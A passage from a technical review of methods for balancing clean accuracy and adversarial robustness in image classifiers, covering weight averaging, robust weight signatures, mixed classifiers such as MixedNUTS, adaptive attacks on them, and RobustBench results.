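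Croce and colleagues also found a case where *w* above 1 helped, but neither network was a standard one. They combined the weights of a network robust to pixel-limited attacks with those of a copy fine-tuned against attacks of limited Euclidean length. With *w* as the first network's share, the combination most robust to pixel-limited attacks had *w* = 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and *w* above 1 on ImageNet. Both combinations were more robust to these attacks than the first network, which was trained against them.

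Giving the standard network a negative weight did help considerably on Conflict Stimuli, a test without attacks in which an object's texture suggests a different class from its shape. The best soups of one standard and three robust networks all used a weight of −0.4 for the standard network, and the top one reached 67.03% accuracy, compared with 59.45% for the adversarially trained network alone. Croce and colleagues suggest that subtracting the standard network reduces the soup's reliance on texture. Since −0.4 was the lowest value they tried, a lower one might do better.

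### Adding robustness as a difference in weights

The interpolation formula can also take the form

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{standard}} + w\,(\theta_{\text{robust}} - \theta_{\text{standard}})$$

The term in brackets is a set of changes that makes a standard network robust. If the same changes also worked on other standard networks, a developer could compute them once and add them to each model without further adversarial training. Ilharco and colleagues had shown that such arithmetic works for some skills. They subtracted a pre-trained network's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy to get a "task vector", which they could add to the pre-trained network, subtract from it or combine with other task vectors.

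Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, tried this for natural corruptions such as blur, fog and camera noise. They did not use adversarial training or test any attacks. Plain subtraction did not work well, so they removed the part of the difference that ordinary training also produces:

1. Train a standard network and a corruption-resistant one from the same initial weights.
2. Subtract the initial weights from each, which gives the change that each kind of training made.
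3. Remove from the second change whatever points in the same direction as the first. What remains is the robust weight signature.

For example, if ordinary training changed two weights by (3, 0) and training on foggy images changed them by (2, 1), the signature would be (0, 1). Adding a multiple of it to the standard network's weights adjusts the network's robustness to fog.

Starting both networks from the same random weights was not enough, because long training from scratch can carry them far apart. The method worked when both started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, or when the robust network started from the finished standard one. It also worked better with only the first five layers of the signature than with all of them, at least for the VGG-16 networks. On CIFAR-10, the average results over 19 corruptions at their highest severity were:

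| VGG-16 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.59% | 65.44% | 1× |
| One network trained on all corruptions | 89.58% | 84.34% | 1× |
| Standard plus the matching signature | 92.59% | 84.86% | 1.7× |
| A separate network for each corruption | 92.59% | 88.97% | 20× |

The third row combines results from more than one network, which is why it appears to gain robustness without losing any clean accuracy. Cai and colleagues measured clean accuracy with the signature removed and corrupted accuracy with the right signature added. This assumes that someone knows the condition of each image, a limitation they acknowledge. If the signature is left in place, clean accuracy falls as the signature's strength increases, as in ordinary interpolation. Against an attacker, deciding when to add the signature would be the same difficult problem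 as gating or routing.

The signatures also transferred between datasets. Signatures from CIFAR-100 raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on corrupted images to 83.01%, almost as high as CIFAR-10's own signatures did. Signatures from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset, raised an ImageNet network's accuracy on corrupted images from 11.14% to 17.53%. Of these methods, this one comes closest to a reusable patch. But Cai and colleagues by default started their networks from the same pre-trained weights, so the results don't show that a signature would help an unrelated network. They also don't show that resistance to attacks would transfer too.

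### Averaging during training

Another option is to keep the two networks close together while they train. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) trains one network on unaltered images and another on attacked ones. After every step, it mixes a small share of their weighted average into a third network, the one users eventually run. Once the first two have had time to learn, it periodically replaces their weights with the third network's and continues training them from there.

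Wang and Wang prove that the third network's error falls as the other two improve, but the proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights. Under that assumption, the loss at the averaged weights cannot exceed the average of the networks' losses, so no barrier could exist. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, as the collapse of the averaged ViT-B16 shows. In practice, the periodic overwriting keeps the networks close enough to average.

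Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, argue that overwriting leaves the networks too little room to specialize. Their method, CARE, adds a term to each network's loss that keeps the two networks' outputs similar on unaltered images. They applied it to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, so it can handle classes it was never specifically trained on. On a smaller CLIP model, CARE was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than periodic overwriting, with 61.06% against 60.52% on clean images and 25.40% against 23.70% under attack.

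Both networks in CARE are adversarially trained. The first learns to match attacked images to the right class name, and the second learns to keep an attacked image's features close to those that the original CLIP computes for the unaltered image. For the larger CLIP model, Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet, which they used for training, and on 13 other datasets. The attack is AutoAttack at 4/255:

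| Image encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| First network (class names) | 77.3% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 28.4% |
| Second network (features) | 73.1% | 37.6% | 61.4% | 33.3% |
| CARE average | 78.1% | 47.1% | 62.2% | 34.5% |

The average beats both networks on three of the four measures, so averaging weights can produce more than a compromise between two models. But it doesn't restore the clean accuracy of the original CLIP encoder, which wasn't part of the average. On the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, it remains almost 11 points below CLIP. Its clean score on ImageNet is higher than CLIP's because it was trained on that dataset.

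### How much retraining do these methods avoid?

The methods differ in how much training they require and in the kind of robustness their developers measured:

| Method | Training required | Robustness measured |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues' soups | Up to three epochs on unaltered images, given a robust network | Attacks and natural shifts |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' adapters | 300 epochs on unaltered and attacked images | Attacks and natural shifts |
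| Cai and colleagues' signatures | One additional network per corruption, from a shared start | Natural corruptions only |
| Wang and Wang's Generalist | Full training of two networks together | Attacks |
| Nguyen and colleagues' CARE | Adversarial fine-tuning of two networks together | Attacks |

Only the soups come close to using models that already exist. The robust ViT-B16 was trained for 300 epochs, and fine-tuning a copy into a standard network takes three more, each of which needs less compute because it involves no attacks. A user who already has a good robust network can therefore get an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy with little extra training. However, because the standard network is a fine-tuned copy of the robust one, a soup can't use a separately trained model such as the ResNet-152 that Bai and colleagues used as g. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned another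 copy for 100 epochs to get higher clean accuracy.

The adapter method is better understood as an alternative to TRADES. Both require a full adversarial training run, but the adapter method produces a range of trade-offs from that run, while TRADES produces only one. Generalist and CARE don't offer this range because the developer sets the proportions of the average before training. CARE also took 83 hours on four GPUs, compared with about 50 for each of the methods it combines.

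## Do the gains survive attacks designed for the combination?

Standard attacks work on a network with averaged weights as they do on any other network. But they can fail on systems that combine two models' outputs, because a vote, a router or a transformation of the logits can block the gradients that most attacks follow. The measured robust accuracy may then be far too high. Testing whether a mixed classifier keeps most of h's robustness therefore requires an attack designed for that classifier.

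### Blocked gradients

Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 114, 115 and 116 all become 128, so the gradient at 115 is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. But lowering the value from 115 to 111, well within the usual limit of eight levels, changes the rounded value to 96. The defence stops the attack from using gradients to find damaging perturbations, but it doesn't remove those perturbations.

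Gradients can also fail in models without an easily spotted step such as rounding. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They trained only the denoiser, using attacked images, for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The combined model kept the classifier's clean accuracy and lost only a few points under 50-step PGD with five restarts. Every part of it was differentiable, yet an attack that approximated the denoiser's gradient succeeded on nearly every image.

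Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was partly effective against these models. Boytsov and colleagues defeated it by choosing one of three such models at random for each query. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, this ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The AutoAttack score was about 15 points above the best on RobustBench in April 2026.

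### What an adaptive attack has to do

Developers' own adaptive attacks are often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 published defences, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques. They started with the simplest attack that might work and added complexity only when it failed, following a few principles:

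- Attack the whole defence, or something close to it, including any step that processes the image first.
- Find the parts that the defence depends on, and target those.
- Use a loss that is high only when the attack is succeeding. The original attack on random mixtures broke this rule, since its loss could rise without either network making a mistake.
- Check that the attack has converged, and try methods that work in different ways.

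If one step of a defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can use the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. For the rounding defence, the replacement could return each pixel value unchanged.

Three of the 13 defences were ensembles. One trained its networks to differ in the probabilities they gave to classes other than the top one, and its developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01, just under a third of the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original attacks, which took only ten steps, had stopped too early. They strengthened the attack one change at a time:

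| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The added attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

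The second ensemble assigned each class a binary code and trained its networks to predict the code's digits. Its implementation took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. An attack that removed the unstable steps, changed the loss and targeted each wrong class in turn cut the ensemble's accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5%. The third ensemble took a majority vote among networks with different numerical precision. Ordinary PGD on the average of their probabilities cut its accuracy to 1.5%.

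Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an ensemble of weak defences still appears weak. A mixed classifier has an advantage over these ensembles because h is robust by itself, so the mixture should keep substantial accuracy under a good attack. The question is how far that accuracy falls below h's.

### AutoAttack's warning flag

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which is automatic, so the leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimization for each image.

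AutoAttack can still fail on a model that meets these conditions. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues describe a network that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had run. AutoAttack left the network with 18.50% accuracy, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%.

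An attack with full access to the network should do at least as well as one that uses only its outputs. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses only outputs, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images in a test set of 10,000) beyond the gradient attacks. RobustBench marks such results as potentially unreliable and invites researchers to submit stronger attacks.

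The flag depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so a defence that obstructs both kinds of attack can avoid it. For randomized models, AutoAttack prints a separate warning to use the version made for them. Boytsov and colleagues found this warning easy to overlook, and that version contains only gradient attacks.

### Defences that adapt at test time

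Another group of add-ons to trained models shows how an apparent gain can turn into a loss. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network each time they classify something. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four were less robust than the model they were meant to protect. Four of the nine, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, show the range:

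| What the defence does | Reported | Retested | Model without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Cleans the image with the help of an attack detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Alters the image to make the classifier more confident | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

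Some of the figures were inflated because AutoAttack discards failed perturbations. Some developers had attacked the underlying robust model and passed the results to their defence, so they tested it mostly on unaltered images. The first defence in the table scored 60.9% in this kind of test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also passed on the perturbations that had failed against the underlying model.

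MixedNUTS does not adapt at test time, since its parameters are fixed in advance, but the third defence resembles it in making the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. Because this hardly changes the predictions, it cannot add robustness. The apparent gain of more than 12 points came from flattening the loss that the attacks were designed to raise. Accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, was the same with and without the defence.

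The MixedNUTS transformation also changes h's confidence but almost none of its answers, so it cannot make h itself more robust. Bai and colleagues attacked h on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and measured 42.9% accuracy with normalized logits and 43.3% with fully transformed ones. The difference is only four images, but we would expect a small increase like this if the transformation slightly obstructed the attack.

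### One perturbation for two models

Whether an attack on MixedNUTS succeeds depends on both g's vote and h's probabilities. If g votes for a wrong class, the attack succeeds if h's probability for the correct class is no more than τ above its probability for that wrong class. If g votes for the correct class, the attack succeeds only if h's probability for some wrong class is more than τ above its probability for the correct class.

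On CIFAR-100, τ is about 0.014. Suppose h's transformed probabilities for an attacked picture of a cat are 0.20 for "cat", 0.19 for "dog" and 0.01 for "truck". If g predicts "dog", the mixture does too, because the gap between "cat" and "dog" is only 0.01, which is below τ. But if g predicts "truck", the gap is 0.19 and the mixture still predicts "cat". Fooling g is therefore not enough unless g predicts a class that h rates almost as probable as the correct one.

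The same perturbation has to lower h's margin and make g's prediction wrong, but one that lowers h's margin often leaves g's prediction correct. The attack therefore needs gradients from both networks, and MixedNUTS blocks or weakens both sets of gradients.

The gradient from g is zero almost everywhere, because its vote stays the same until another class overtakes the current one. The gradient from h passes through a clamp and a power function, which together are nearly flat near zero. With the power of 3.57 fitted for CIFAR-100, the power function is about 1,000 times steeper at a clamped value of 0.75 than at 0.05. An attacker trying to promote a low-valued class would see almost no response to small changes, although a larger change might work.

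A gate is a further target, but adding a term that rewarded a lower α made little difference to the gates trained on AutoAttack.

### Two attacks built for MixedNUTS

Bai and colleagues designed two versions of AutoAttack to get around these obstacles. The first takes its gradients from a differentiable stand-in for the mixture:

$$\tilde m(x) = \log\Big((1-a)\,\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)) + 0.9\,a\,\mathrm{softmax}(h(x)) + 0.1\,a\,\mathrm{softmax}(h^M(x))\Big)$$

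Here $h^M$ is h with transformed logits, and *a* is the stand-in's own mixing weight. The stand-in uses g's ordinary probabilities instead of its vote, which restores the missing gradient without changing the class g predicts. Nine-tenths of h's share comes from its original logits, which respond more smoothly to changes in the image than the transformed ones do. The remaining tenth comes from the transformed logits, so the stand-in keeps some information about the transformation.

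The stand-in needs a separate weight because the weight fitted for CIFAR-100, 0.986, would leave g with almost no influence when most of h's probabilities are untransformed. Bai and colleagues switched off every part of the transformation except the normalization, then calculated *a* with their usual search.

The gradient attacks use the stand-in's gradients, but an attack counts as successful only if it fools the real mixture. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it runs directly on the real mixture. The main MixedNUTS results, including 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, come from these attacks combined. Square Attack did not break any image that the gradient attacks had missed.

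To check whether bypassing the transformation mattered, Bai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test using only the transformed logits for h's contribution. Measured accuracy rose to 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. All four attacks missed more than 100 other vulnerable images.

At 42.97%, the mixture would have looked slightly more robust than h alone, which scored 42.67%. The 42.97% figure is too high by more than a point, which is more than the whole loss of robustness that Bai and colleagues report for this mixture. AutoAttack's standard check would not have flagged the error, because 12 images in 10,000 is only 0.12 points and the flag appears only above 0.2.

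The second attack, a gradient bypass, is a form of BPDA. It builds a single output from the real mixture *m* and the stand-in:

$$\tilde m(x) + \mathrm{stop}\big(m(x) - \tilde m(x)\big)$$

The function "stop" leaves the value in brackets unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. If the stand-in's output for a class is −2 and the real output is −3, the total is −2 + (−1) = −3. The total always equals the real output, but its gradient comes from the stand-in. Attack programs written for ordinary networks can use this version without modification, so Bai and colleagues submitted it to RobustBench.

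The two attacks give similar results:

| Dataset | Accuracy, stand-in attack | Accuracy, gradient bypass | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.71% | 70.08% | 37 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.80% | 41.91% | 11 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 58.50% | 58.62% | 6 of 5,000 |

The first attack calculates the loss from the stand-in's output, and the second calculates it from the real output. Bai and colleagues conclude that either attack evaluates MixedNUTS reliably. But both attacks take their gradients from the same stand-in, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated attacks. If those gradients point away from some successful perturbations, both attacks could miss them.

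Two simple changes could strengthen the test. The attacks kept the share of original logits at 0.9, but an attacker could try several values for each image. An evaluator could also count an image as broken if either attack succeeds. Croce and Hein point out that attacks with similar overall results often succeed on different images, so accuracy measured this way could be lower than either figure in the table.

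### What the margin lemma adds

Attacks on the mixture give an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and the margin lemma gives a lower bound. For the lower bound, an evaluator can ignore g and look for the smallest margin that an attacker can produce in h. The mixture's robust accuracy is at least the share of images on which h stays correct by a margin of more than τ.

This floor is proven only where h is certified. For the uncertified models in MixedNUTS, it depends on margins that Bai and colleagues estimated by attacking h, and all three mixtures fell slightly below it.

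The lemma still limits what a future attack could do. Any new perturbation that makes a correct answer wrong must also reduce h's margin to τ or below, so a large fall in the mixture's accuracy would require a large weakness in h that earlier attacks had missed. Researchers have tested h more widely than the mixture. RobustBench reports that MALT, an attack Melamed and colleagues published in 2024, lowered the robust CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

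This is more reassuring about h's answers than about its margins. If an attack reduces h's margin to 0.01 without changing its answer, the leaderboard still counts h as correct. In the mixture, however, that margin is below the threshold of 0.014, so a wrong prediction from g could change the answer.

### The RobustBench entries and MeanSparse

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation it has accepted. These were the relevant entries in April 2026:

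| Dataset | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model in MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture with a gate | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust model in both mixtures | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.91% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixture with a gate | 85.21% | 38.72% | 38.72% |

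The best known figures for MixedNUTS come from Bai and colleagues' own stand-in attack. For the mixtures with a gate, the two columns are equal because RobustBench lists no stronger result, which isn't evidence that anyone tried to find one. The leaderboard lists no attacks by outside researchers on any of these mixtures. This leaves room for doubt, because Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences even though most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

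MeanSparse, another add-on to trained robust models, shows what a tailored attack can do to a leaderboard result. It replaces activations that are close to their average with the average itself, which is meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit. Replacing a range of values with one constant also makes the gradient zero over that range. The tailored attack ran both forms of Auto-PGD with BPDA, and RobustBench lists its results beside those of AutoAttack:

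| Model | Without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to improve all three models by one to about two points under AutoAttack, but it made them less robust under the tailored attack. Here too, RobustBench does not flag any of the inaccurate AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable.

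MixedNUTS uses the first and third models in this table as h, so the two methods can be compared directly. The tailored attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by 3.14 points on the first model and 2.53 on the third. The corresponding drops for MixedNUTS were 0.37 and 0.11 points. They were smaller partly because Bai and colleagues had built the gradient bypass into the version they submitted, which gave AutoAttack usable gradients from the start.

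MixedNUTS also makes a more modest claim than MeanSparse, which was supposed to add robustness but lost its whole gain under the tailored attack. MixedNUTS gives up a little robustness for higher clean accuracy, which no attack can reduce because it is measured on unattacked images. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robustness. A better attack could increase that loss, but it would have to break several hundred more images before the loss matched the gain.

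### Larger perturbations and unfamiliar attacks

Raising the perturbation limit is a useful check for blocked gradients. At a limit of half the full brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. The ensemble based on binary codes still scored nearly 40% at that limit, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack was failing. Bai and colleagues do not report this check for MixedNUTS.

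Larger perturbations would probably reduce the mixture's accuracy more than h's. The search sets τ so that, at the usual perturbation limit, h's margin stays above τ on about 98.5% of the images it gets right. With larger perturbations, h's margins shrink, and some of the images it still gets right fall below τ. A user who expects larger perturbations could rerun the search with margins measured at the new limit, but τ would then be lower and g could correct fewer clean errors.

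Unfamiliar types of attack raise a similar problem. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks' confidence is a poor guide to their errors under such attacks, so a mixture tuned on pixel-limited attacks could favor g's prediction on images that h classifies correctly but with low confidence.

Changes in the images could have the same effect. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on variants of the dataset, so much of h's advantage may carry over. But they also found that robust networks were worse than standard ones at identifying pictures from outside CIFAR-10, such as house numbers and textures, by low confidence. Bai and colleagues cite OODRobustBench, a benchmark for adversarial robustness on shifted data, but report no results on it for MixedNUTS.

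## What does the recovered accuracy say about the trade-off?

Mixing recovers part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, and most of the gain survives the attacks that Bai and colleagues designed for their mixtures. Accuracy and robustness may therefore conflict less than the trade-off curves of single networks suggest. But the mixtures had more training data and computing power than the robust classifier h alone, and either could explain some of the improvement.

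### Accuracy that costs no robustness

An image that h misclassifies without an attack already counts as a robust failure, so correcting it cannot lower robust accuracy. For the robust CIFAR-100 model in MixedNUTS, the 10,000 test images fall into three groups:

| Result for h | Images | What a mixture must do to match h |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 2,478 | Nothing |
| Right until attacked | 3,255 | Classify the unaltered image correctly |
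| Right under every attack tried | 4,267 | Classify every perturbed version correctly |

In principle, a mixture could use g's answer on all 2,478 images in the top row and h's answer on the rest, with no loss of robustness. Changing the answer on one image affects the robustness of another only if the two are within the perturbation limit of each other, and the perfect-gate theorem assumes that images of different classes are never that close.

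MixedNUTS correctly classifies 786 more unaltered images than h and 87 fewer attacked ones. It loses those 87 because it cannot always distinguish attacked images from unaltered ones. Suppose that on each of two pictures, h has slightly more confidence in "wolf" than in "dog", while g has very high confidence in "dog". One is an unaltered dog that h gets wrong, and the other is an attacked wolf that h gets right. A rule that uses only the two models' outputs has to give both pictures the same label, so it can get only one of them right.

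The corrected images almost certainly remain easy to attack. On each of them h is wrong, so the right answer comes from g, and AutoAttack reduces g's accuracy to 0.00%. MixedNUTS always returns either g's class or h's class, so once an attacker has fooled g, the mixture can be right only if the same perturbation happens to correct h. Bai and colleagues did not measure how many corrected images withstand an attack, but their totals are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, h classifies 32.6% of images correctly only when they are not attacked, compared with 41.3% for MixedNUTS.

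The loss function used in adversarial training may partly explain why h makes clean errors that bring no robustness on the images concerned. It counts only the worst permitted version of each image, so classifying the unaltered image correctly does little to reduce the loss if an attack will succeed anyway.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. While adversarially training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they selected the pictures that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify. Training on much weaker perturbations of these pictures hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitably weak perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations of all the other pictures instead badly damaged robustness. Full-strength attacks on the most fragile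 pictures therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy without adding much robustness.

### How much of the gap does mixing close?

The table shows how much of the difference in clean accuracy between h and g MixedNUTS recovers, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Gap between h and g | Recovered | Share of the gap | Robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 1.92 | 37% | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.16 | 7.86 | 49% | 0.87 |
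| ImageNet | 7.26 | 2.56 | 35% | 1.06 |

The mixture with a trained gate closed 38% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100, but it lost 2.63 and 3.95 points of robust accuracy.

The loss of robustness also depends on the type of attack. Bai and colleagues report that OODRobustBench tested the gated mixture against attacks of a different kind from those used in training, and found it more robust than h alone, as well as more accurate on unaltered images. Neither network was trained on such attacks, so h's advantage over g may be smaller.

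The shares in the table depend on which standard model is used as g. A weaker one would narrow the gap in clean accuracy and could make the same mixture look more successful, so it helps to compare robust models with a wider range of standard models.

### Robust and ordinary models compared

VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026, compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary models. Its reference points include the best ordinary model on each dataset and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The gaps are in percentage points:

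| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap, same architecture | Smallest gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 12.01 | 7.92 | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 4.04 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 29.47 | 13.96 | 10.87 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 9.52 |

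Mixtures have the smallest gap in all three rows with a limit per pixel value. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.50%, so the gap of 4.27 points corresponds to a clean accuracy of 95.23%, the gated mixture's score. In the text, Bunzel attributes this gap to MixedNUTS, but its 95.19% would leave a gap of 4.31 points. The smallest CIFAR-100 gap corresponds to 85.21%, also the gated mixture's score. The smallest ImageNet gap corresponds to 81.48%, the score of MixedNUTS, although in the text Bunzel names an adversarially trained ConvNeXt as the closest to a typical ordinary model.

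The same-architecture column uses only exact matches, which exist for fewer than half of the CIFAR models. Bunzel also reports averages that substitute a related architecture where no exact match exists, but the CIFAR-100 average appears to contain an error. For a WideResNet-70-16, it uses an ordinary accuracy of 95.34% as the baseline, which is VanillaBench's figure for a smaller WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in VanillaBench scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The error would overstate how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training.

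Even when the architectures match exactly, the average robust model is 4 to 14 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, so differences in architecture explain only part of the gap.

### The standard models' extra data

The standard models in the MixedNUTS experiments learned from more real photographs than the robust ones. For both CIFAR datasets, g is a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Some of the "recovered" accuracy may therefore be accuracy that h would have lacked even with ordinary training.

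The ordinarily trained WideResNets on VanillaBench provide a baseline for estimating how much of the lost accuracy MixedNUTS recovers. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS scores 95.19%, compared with 95.34% for an ordinary WideResNet, so it recovers nearly all of the loss. On CIFAR-100, it scores 83.08%, which is 2.3 points above the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while h is 5.5 points below it. Adversarial training did not remove those extra 2.3 points, so part of the CIFAR-100 gain must come from g's better data or design. The estimate is rough because h is a larger WideResNet, and an ordinarily trained version of it might score higher than the baseline.

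Extra data cannot explain the whole effect, because mixing also improved the trade-off for the ResNet-18 pair and the two TRADES networks, where g had no extra data.

Robust models can benefit from more data too. In the CIFAR-10 results that Bai and colleagues collected, one group's TRADES training reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.20% under AutoAttack, and the same group reached 91.10% and 65.88% with additional unlabelled images. A fairer comparison for MixedNUTS would be a single robust model made by adversarially fine-tuning the pre-trained ResNet-152. The MixedNUTS experiments don't include this comparison.

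### The cost of running two networks

MixedNUTS needs 25% more arithmetic per image than h on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and 101% more on ImageNet. The increase is modest on the CIFAR datasets because g, a ResNet-152, needs much less computation than h there. On CIFAR-10, g takes 30 billion operations per image, compared with 121 billion for h. The increase in storage varies less across datasets, with 87% more parameters on both CIFAR datasets and 99% more on ImageNet.

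It is unclear whether a single network with the same resources could do as well as a mixture. Bai and colleagues compared their mixtures with a larger TRADES network, which did no better than the original TRADES network. But they trained it on the original's schedule, and they point out that no single set of adversarial training settings works for every network.

That result is weak evidence against the size explanation, because larger robust networks usually perform better. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) trained robust CIFAR-10 networks of several sizes. Going from 1 million to 21 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 78.87% to 83.93% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.29% to 53.52%.

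The same pattern appears among the strongest models. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which beats the robust CIFAR-10 model in MixedNUTS on both measures. It is 4.0 points more robust than the full MixedNUTS classifier and 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. The models were also trained differently, so this is not a controlled test of size, but it suggests that enlarging a single network can improve robustness considerably, while adding a standard network mainly improves clean accuracy. A user who wants both could use the larger network as h.

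### Better training methods

Retraining aims to produce one network with a better balance, so that there is no need to run two. Wang and colleagues based one such method on their finding about fragile pictures. It weakens the attacks on those pictures and adds a consistency term to the loss. To compute the term, the method attacks two altered copies of a picture, such as different crops, and blends the results. The term encourages the network's output on this blend to match the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies.

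They built their strongest version on an earlier method and compared it with 11 others, all using a PreActResNet-18, a small network similar to the ResNet-18. Three of the results show how the field has moved. Each pair gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | Year | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights during training | 2018 | 83.50% / 49.89% | 57.26% / 25.83% |
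| RPAT | 2025 | 82.27% / 50.75% | 56.43% / 27.63% |
| Robust Alignment | 2026 | 82.76% / 51.65% | 56.92% / 28.08% |

The newest method is the most robust on both datasets and slightly more accurate on clean images than RPAT, the best 2025 method. But its clean accuracy is still below the 2018 method's. So on small networks without extra data, better training has mostly improved robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 paper on a robustness add-on, also reports a modest drop in clean accuracy and calls it a common trade-off.

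### Learning from two teachers

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. With a standard and a robust teacher, a student could in principle learn what a mixture knows and then run alone. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, minimize

$$(1-b)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\, T_{\text{clean}}(x)\big) + b\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\, T_{\text{robust}}(x')\big)$$

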